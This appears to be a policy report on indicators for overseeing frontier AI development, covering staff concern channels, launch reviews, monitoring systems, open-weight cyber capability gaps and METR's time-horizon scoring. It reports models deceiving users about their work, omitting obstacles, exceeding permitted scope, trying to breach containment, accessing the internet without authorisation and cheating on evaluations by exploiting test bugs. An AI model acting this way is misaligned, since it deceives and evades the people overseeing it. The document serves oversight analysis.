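An earlier draft of the law covered contractors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Their exclusion matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their safeguards by attacking them, and the assessors now embedded at OpenAI are probably not covered either. In January, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet the law's definition of a large frontier developer.

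Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. Reports about that officer could go to board members, and the officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs employees to a separate Raising Concerns Policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its summer 2025 safety index that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

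A published policy doesn't guarantee a good response, and some of the OpenAI employees who took their security worries to the board came away dissatisfied.

### Candidate indicators

Most indicators of staff concern can rise for a good reason or a bad one.

| Indicator | Bad reason for a rise | Good or harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports per 100 staff | More problems | More trust in the channel |
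| Share of reports made anonymously | Fear of managers | A new, simpler anonymous form |
| Time to a substantive reply | Investigators are overloaded or avoid a hard subject | A few unusually complex cases |
| Share of reports upheld | More serious problems | Fairer investigations |
| Retaliation claims | Managers punish critics | Staff have learned their rights |
| Departures from safety teams | Lost confidence in the company | Better offers elsewhere |
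| Share of staff who call a named model unsafe in an anonymous survey | Weak safeguards | Staff have seen more of the test results |
| Written dissents to launch decisions | Riskier launches | Safety leads feel freer to object |

The time to a substantive reply is the easiest indicator to set a limit on, because the company controls it and a slow reply is rarely a good sign. A company could require a reply to the content of the concern within ten working days and send every late case to a director. An automatic acknowledgement should not count as a reply.

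### Do more reports mean a worse company?

Evidence from other industries mostly suggests the opposite. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. After adjustment for other differences between them, companies with one standard deviation more reports had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the following three years.

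Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. Better-led units had higher recorded error rates, though she had expected them to make fewer errors. Her interviews suggested that nurses in these units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them.

Neither result transfers directly to frontier AI. Eight units is a very small sample, and most corporate reports concern matters such as harassment or theft, where investigators know what a violation looks like. Healthy companies may also have more reports and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. Still, a board has no good reason to assume that a rise in reports is bad news.

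As with near misses, the number of reported concerns depends on how many people have a concern and how many of them report it. An anonymous survey with the questions "Do you have a serious safety concern?" and "Have you reported it?" separates the two effects.

### Silence, small teams and targets

If nobody reports anything, staff may have no concerns, or they may be afraid to raise them. In 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Their earlier public silence did not mean they were satisfied.

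In a small group, a lack of reports may also be due to chance. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines, found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2024, on all subjects. At that rate, a safety group of 200 people would file about three reports a year and none at all in almost half of all quarters. A board would probably need several years of data to notice a change in such a low rate.

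Anonymity is also hard to keep in small teams. If a survey shows that five members of a six-person team think a model is unsafe, their manager can probably guess who they are. A company can combine small teams' results before sharing them, but this may hide the concerns of the one team that knows about the problem.

Statisticians also have a method in which each employee privately flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads and always answers "yes" on tails. A "yes" to "Should we hold back this model?" then does not prove that the employee wants to hold it back. If 62% answer yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 12 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 24%. The method needs many respondents. The true share probably lies between 18% and 30% with 1,000 respondents, but between 5% and 43% with 100.

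Targets can make all of these indicators unreliable. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping the number of reports low can settle concerns informally, discourage staff from using the channel or classify safety complaints as something else. A target for a high number of reports would produce trivial ones. Companies should therefore set limits on how they handle reports, such as a maximum time to reply, but no target for the number of reports.

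### A rule for written dissent

Safety leads who disagree with a launch are few, well informed and easy to identify, so a company can act on each objection without waiting for a trend. One possible rule, with invented numbers, has four steps:

1. The board's safety committee approves a list of eight safety leads, such as the heads of cyber evaluations and weight security. Nobody can remove a lead without its consent.
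2. Before the company releases a model, gives it to staff generally or tests it with its safeguards switched off, each lead signs "agree", "disagree" or "not enough information".
3. Every answer other than "agree" goes unedited to the committee within 24 hours, with the lead's reasons, even if the lead later withdraws it.
4. The chief executive replies in writing. The company may proceed 48 hours after the committee has received both documents, unless the committee stops it.

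The leads have no veto, but the committee can no longer claim it wasn't told. Requiring everyone to sign also means that nobody has to guess what a person's silence means. The first step addresses a weakness of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members owe their seats to the executives they advise.

The space shuttle Challenger disaster shows why the rule should cover withdrawn objections. The night before the launch in January 1986, the company that made the booster rockets advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. Its managers then reversed the advice, although their engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition. They still wouldn't have known under a rule that forwarded only the company's standing objections.

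The Hugging Face attack is a harder test. OpenAI said the research model behind most of the damage was "never intended for public release" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied. Even the broader version would have failed if the leads had not known about the earlier escapes, so the form they sign should list every open security incident. Before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the form would have had to list the sightings of 26 May and 27 June, and at least one lead would probably have asked for more information.

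The rule would not have picked up Coxon's concerns, because he was not a safety lead and he objected to the race between companies rather than to one model. Hubinger, who rates the risk from present models as low, could have signed "agree" for each of those models and still feared what they would lead to. The board needs the survey to learn about such concerns.

The rule also has to produce a manageable number of alerts. If each of the eight leads independently objects to 5% of decisions, the committee will receive at least one objection on 34% of them (1 − 0.95^8), or about four of 12 decisions a year. If each objects to 20%, that rises to 83%, or about ten decisions a year, and directors may begin to treat dissent as a formality. In practice the leads will talk to one another, so their objections will probably cluster on fewer decisions.

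Executives could still press a lead not to record an objection. Some of these conversations will be useful, because a lead who threatens to dissent might get two more weeks of testing, which would improve the launch without adding to the count of recorded objections. In others, the lead will give in. The committee should therefore meet each lead alone at least twice a year and ask which objections they left off the form.

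## Launch process: testing time, review completion and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Besides written dissent, a company can collect signals from its launch process, such as how long people tested the model, which reviews they finished and which problems were still open on release day. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch process stopped a model that the company had planned to sell within weeks.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

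On Monday 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had begun releasing only 25 days earlier. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose account thezvi quotes. The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas:

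- Deception towards users. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.
- Scope authorisation. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. A dashboard that tracked only completed tasks would have shown only an improvement. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

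OpenAI plans to investigate the regression and hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning to produce later GPT-6 models. The decision to shelve Astra was separate from the training pause that followed the September escape, and Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. The press accounts include no scores or pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

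### What changed after GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had weighed similar evidence and decided the other way. On 25 April it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

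OpenAI then adopted a rule to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could judge them only by rough proxies or testers' impressions and even if trials with users looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

The GPT-6.1 decision fits this rule but covers only the easier half of it, because the alignment tests showed the problem. A decision to overrule good test results because of someone's impression would be stronger evidence that OpenAI had changed.

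OpenAI's next release also shows how much depends on where a developer sets its threshold for release. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card reports that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reason to think the new problem was milder, but outsiders can't compare the two without published scores.

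A company could instead set a rule in advance that a new model may not ship if it does worse than its predecessor on honesty or scope. The rule has to allow some tolerance for measurement error, and the declines it permits can add up. Suppose a model misreports its work in 2% of tasks and the rule allows each successor to be half a percentage point worse. After six more releases, the rate could reach 5% without a violation. Each new model should therefore be compared with the best earlier one.

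### Seven measures of a launch

| Measure | Public example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing on the final version | Some testers of OpenAI's o3 reportedly had less than a week in 2025 | A short test can be enough for some risks and useless for others |
| Outside evaluators' days of access | Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has six people at OpenAI for four months | Evaluators may see only part of what they need |
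| Share of required reviews complete at launch | OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent | A careless review counts as complete |
| Checks waived | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, because it did not consider it a frontier model | A company can decide that a check never applied |
| Findings still open | GPT-6.2 leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | A grave finding counts the same as a minor one |
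| Changes made after testing | OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Careful repairs and last-minute patches look alike |
| Days from release to safety report | Google published a model card 22 days after it first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 | A prompt report can be thin |

The 2025 figures for testing time come from the Financial Times, which reported in April that OpenAI had cut the time for staff and outside testers from months to days. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. Testers also complained that they often tested an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests.

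Automation does save time. A thousand short tests can run side by side in an hour if there are enough computers. But this does not help with models that work on one task for days. If a test task takes three days and a repair takes four, a company needs ten days to test the model, repair it and test it again. A company with only a week can find the fault and fix it, but it will release a version that nobody has tested on that task. (These numbers are invented.)

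Developers should therefore count days of testing from the last change to the model or its safeguards, at least for tests that the change could affect. By that measure, adjusting GPT-6.2's refusals restarted the count for tests of jailbreak resistance and possibly for tests of excessive refusal, but not necessarily for tests of hacking ability.

More recent evidence suggests that time is still short. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint) quotes a 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly". According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an October essay that releases follow one another too quickly for staff to work carefully. OpenAI says its safety practices continue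 to improve. Neither man gave a number of days, which a board would need.

Access for outsiders has improved more clearly. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days in total. Apollo's six people will spend about 500 person-days there if they all work full time. However, no particular release depends on this access, and several models could launch before the team finishes.

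thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential material from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that Altman had promised access equal to an employee's. A dashboard should list what the evaluators could not see next to the number of testing days.

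### Three stages and two reviews

The GPT-6.1 decision concerned a public release, but a model can do harm long before that. In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before internal use and one before public release, each covering both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes in detail the three stages that these reviews separate.

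| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment, which OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to breach, and monitoring of all the model's output |
| Internal use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Before this stage, tests of alignment and monitorability, some of them based on replayed coding sessions, and the same misuse classifiers that the public version has |
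| External use | Whatever customers connect it to | Before this stage, more safety tests, automated attacks, a look back at alerts from internal use, a system card and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

OpenAI considers the move to internal use a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. During research, OpenAI relies on containment because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Outside the sandbox, it has to rely more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. The review before internal use therefore deserves as much board attention as the launch review, even though it will draw less attention from customers and the press.

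Completion of stage reviews can also be measured. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes Control Room, a central system that gives every research task its own identifier and can block a model from continuing. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system. The share of agent tasks with an approved safety justification should therefore be 100%, and each task found outside Control Room is an exception that someone has to explain.

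Control Room stops a model within 35 seconds of an order, but it does not shorten the time people need to give the order. On 20 September a person began reviewing the alert about the model's unauthorised internet access within minutes, but staff did not stop the work until two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reports.

In August, OpenAI said that monitoring across all these stages takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies substantially between training and evaluation tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) equates this with a fifth of a computing cluster, which is slightly too high. If the monitored work takes 100 units and the monitoring 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. On the same computers, a 30-day job made up entirely of monitored work would take 36 days.

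A team that is late for a launch will be tempted to win back those six days, so the monitoring share is a useful process indicator. If it falls from 20% to 12%, coverage figures would show whether engineers made the monitors more efficient or somebody switched them off for part of the work.

### Safety cases before training continues

Reviews between stages still leave a long gap, because a model can become dangerous in the middle of training. OpenAI's September guidelines, published on the same day that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, address this gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use.

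Ideally, the documentation that OpenAI wants before a frontier run continues would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The company calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend, among other things, that developers:

- keep training from rewarding models that cheat on their tasks, and stop automated graders from seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to disguise it;
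- track whether models notice that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness that block further work;
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter;
- trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or to grade other models.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the research lead or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review a training run's safety case and could each veto the run. This would be a change from the 2025 Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The run's leaders would also be accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and their response to incidents.

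Three vetoes protect less than they seem to if the reviewers depend on one another. If each misses a serious flaw 30% of the time and they work independently, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases (0.3³). If they all rely on the same summary and the summary leaves the flaw out, all three miss it every time. The reviewers' jobs are not fully independent either. aidatumpoint reports that OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that people at one level of management don't hold all the vetoes.

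The guidelines also include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This pause would probably not have stopped the September run any sooner, because a person was already looking at the alert.

### A completed review can be a bad one

A board cannot tell from a completed launch checklist whether the checks were any good. One example is the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. A completion rate would have been green before those failures appeared. OpenAI then built new tests from what it had learned.

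Tests can also miss failures because they are too short. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it bases its decisions on fixed test scores as well as evidence from training, internal use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. This makes reviews better informed but harder to verify with a checklist.

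The most direct measure to track alongside testing time and review completion is how often a review changes a decision. A change could be a cancelled or delayed launch, a narrower group of users, an added safeguard or a test that staff had to repeat. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a change, but the GPT-4o update does not, although testers had raised the right concern.

If reviews never change anything, they may be a formality, or teams may be fixing problems early because they know the reviewers are strict. Launches are also too few for firm conclusions. If reviews changed none of a company's last 12 launches, they could still change as many as 22% of its launches in the long run, by the same reasoning as for a clean test record.

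A company can learn more by having a second team repeat some of the reviews without seeing the original verdict. If the second team finds ten serious problems and the first had found six of them, the first review caught 60% of what the second team could find. Repeating every review would be slow, but doing so for one launch in four might be practical. Ninety days after each review, the company should also count the serious problems found since then that the reviewers could have caught.

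Someone above the reviewers has to see these figures and be able to act on them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that the board's Safety and Security Committee can, in effect, halt a model's release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and the company acted on them. To find out whether its own oversight adds anything, a board would have to count the launches that the committee changed after management had approved them.

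## Outside conditions: UK measurements of open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' strongest hacking abilities from most customers. How much harm this prevents depends partly on what attackers can download instead, so developers also need indicators from outside the company. The indicator researchers have measured most is how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

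The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first published a figure for cyber ability in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro from April and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 from June, with older closed models on two kinds of test:

- On 70 short hacking tasks, each model had five attempts per task. The tasks range from ones that a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
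- On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest hacking models.

AISI concluded that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. The new range describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro, whose gap on the simulated network must be more than seven months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its tools for them.

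AISI warns against extending the result to other abilities. For example, a four-month gap in hacking is not evidence of how large the gap is in biology. AISI also does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Four months or eight

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the gap in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one index and repeated the comparison for each day of the period.

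Epoch and AISI also count the months differently. Suppose closed model A comes out on 1 January, a clearly better closed model B on 1 March, and an open model equal to A on 1 June. AISI would count from A's release and report five months. Epoch would count from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open one, and report three months. If no better open model appears, Epoch's gap grows daily and reaches five months on 1 August.

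Epoch also counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap rose to six months. The four-month figure is above Epoch's earlier average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so Epoch's estimate of the gap grew while AISI's shrank.

Epoch thinks its index may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look too large.

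DeepSeek V4-Pro's measured lag behind the frontier depended on the choice of tests. It was about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected, but eight months on tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had chosen in advance, some of them non-public (CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4-Pro has an even chance.

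Newer measurements cover stronger open models. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released in August.

| Published in 2026 | Evaluator | Open model | Subject | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields | 8 |
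| May | Epoch AI | Best available each day | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 (from release dates) |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 (from release dates) |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

A single test can give a much smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, covers a test by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. The models followed multi-step instructions, so the test is weaker evidence of how well they would carry out attacks they had to plan themselves.

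### When a restricted ability becomes free

A developer that restricts a dangerous model prevents less harm once a freely available model has the same capabilities. The open model's safeguards are also likely to be weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the model's developer, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

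A company can turn the gap between closed and open-weight models into an indicator by listing each ability it restricts, noting the date a closed model first had it, and adding the shortest and longest plausible gaps to that date. This gives a range of dates by which attackers should have the ability for free.

The method would have worked for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and a gap of four to seven months puts a comparable open-weight model between August and November. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The weights were therefore due at the end of August, near the early end of the range. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's results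 on the ExploitBench test, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. But this is one ability and one forecast, and Barry's wider index shows a longer gap.

The next forecast concerns attacks on a well-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over such a simulated network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no planted attack path, but it also had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the estimated date for a comparable open model is between early January and early April 2027. A company that started counting on 1 December, when AISI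 published its result, would expect the open model three months too late.

The company must also decide when an open model counts as matching a closed one. In the joint UK and US test, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, even though an evaluator could reasonably report that Kimi K3 was far behind. The estimate should therefore give the date of the first success, with the date of equal reliability as a second figure.

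The early date matters most because it limits how long defenders have. If hospitals and software makers need nine months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and an open model may arrive four months after the closed one, defenders could be five months short. The developer can reduce the shortfall by giving defenders the model before other customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

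These dates need actions attached to them, for example:

| State of the estimate | Action |
|---|---|
| A closed model first shows the ability | Give vetted defenders access within two weeks and tell national cyber agencies what to expect |
| Three months to the early date | Test the strongest open models on the same tasks every month, and tell the board's safety committee which critical software still lacks fixes |
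| An open model succeeds once | Within a week, recalculate the risk, warn customers and review which restrictions still prevent harm |

### Attackers, tools and defences

Developers, security companies and governments report criminal and state use late. GTG-1002's use of Claude became public about eight weeks after Anthropic detected it. Government warnings take about as long. AISI saw the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, dates the call to action by the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to late June. Security companies may be quicker but have a commercial interest. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, relays that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August.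 Such reports can confirm that attackers have an ability, but a board should not wait for them.

An old model can become more dangerous without a new release if it gets better scaffolding (the software and tools around it) or a larger computing budget. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take people 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. It also found that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. An attacker who gives an open model a large token budget could therefore get better results than evaluators got from a closed model on a small budget.

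Attacks can cost less with open models. At list prices, one of AISI's long network attacks costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer can track the effects of scaffolding and budgets by rerunning its old models and the leading open ones each quarter with the newest tools. Its results would then be at most three months old, while published studies can be older.

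Changes in defences matter because the same model does less damage to better-protected targets. One useful measure is the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A developer can calculate the patch gap of major software from public release dates, with almost no delay. It is much harder to find out how well hospitals or power companies are protected, and surveys may be a year old.

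### Should a rival's release loosen safeguards?

Evidence that attackers have a comparable model can also be used to argue for weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases allows weaker safeguards if the company can "rigorously confirm" such a release, meets conditions on public notice and overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic also considers competitors when deciding whether to pause.

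The case for such clauses rests on marginal risk. If a criminal can download GLM-5.3, blocking the same request on a closed model mostly inconveniences people with no bad intentions. Hugging Face had this problem in July when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards of closed Claude models misclassified the investigation as hacking and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* adds that nobody can draw up a list of a few hundred approved organisations that anticipates who will be attacked next, and argues that restrictions have moved the frontier instead of curbing attacks.

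The argument applies only to capabilities that open models already have. Open models trail by several months, so a developer's newest model can usually do things that no open model can. GLM-5.3 may weaken the case for blocking what Mythos Preview could do in April, but not for blocking what only Astra can do. The capabilities must also be in the same field, so a match in another field cannot justify weaker safeguards in biology.

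Critics also object that each developer can cite another's weaker rules to justify loosening its own, until standards fall everywhere. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective stops two companies from doing this to each other, since each would have to be stricter than the other. The requirement does little when the competitor is an open model with almost no working safeguards. By Anthropic's figures, a company whose filters fail half the time would still be more protective than Z.AI was. Protection then depends mostly on the condition on overall risk, which is vulnerable to risk creep. If ten developers loosen their rules in turn and each raises the number of successful attacks by 3%, no single increase looks meaningful, but the total rises by 34%.

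Some of the disagreement is about who gains from wider access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, expects a system that stops one attack to go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, who helped write SaferAI's framework, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The patch study supports Papadatos on speed, since attackers could use Mozilla's fixes before users had them. Hugging Face's experience supports access for defenders, which a company can widen without giving everyone the same access.

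Supporters of the clauses can reply that public notice limits abuse. Notice helps most if the company gives it before the change, say 30 days ahead, and names the rival model, the tests on which it matched and the safeguards the company wants to remove. AISI or CAISI could then repeat the comparison. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks cut its model's apparent gap from eight months to two, and a company that wants to relax its safeguards could choose benchmarks that make a rival's model look more capable in the same way. The permission should also expire when the company releases a stronger model, because the old comparison no longer applies.

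A 30-day notice period cannot stop a company that is willing to take the criticism, and competitors may use the time to prepare cuts of their own. A regulator with a veto could stop the company, but then the rules would have to cover open models too. The White House's voluntary framework does not cover them, according to The Next Web. Weight security should be exempt from any relaxation, because a thief who published a developer's newest weights would immediately close the gap between open and closed models.

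## Misleading readings: METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

An indicator is useful only while its reading rises and falls with the risk. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same test runs, and the highest was about 24 times the lowest.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these runs.

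| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The scoring rule matters so much because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of 16 hours each. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Suppose also that its odds of success (successes divided by failures) fall by a third each time the tasks get twice as long. (These numbers are invented, and in practice the scoring rule also changes how fast the odds fall.)

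- If cheating counts as failure, the odds at 16 hours are 30 to 70, or 0.43. They reach 0.96 for tasks a quarter as long, so the horizon is slightly under 4 hours.
- If the evaluators discard the cheating, the odds are 30 to 30 and the horizon is 16 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. They are still 1.04 for tasks four times as long, so the horizon is slightly over 64 hours.

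Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that range, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

### What one number would have hidden

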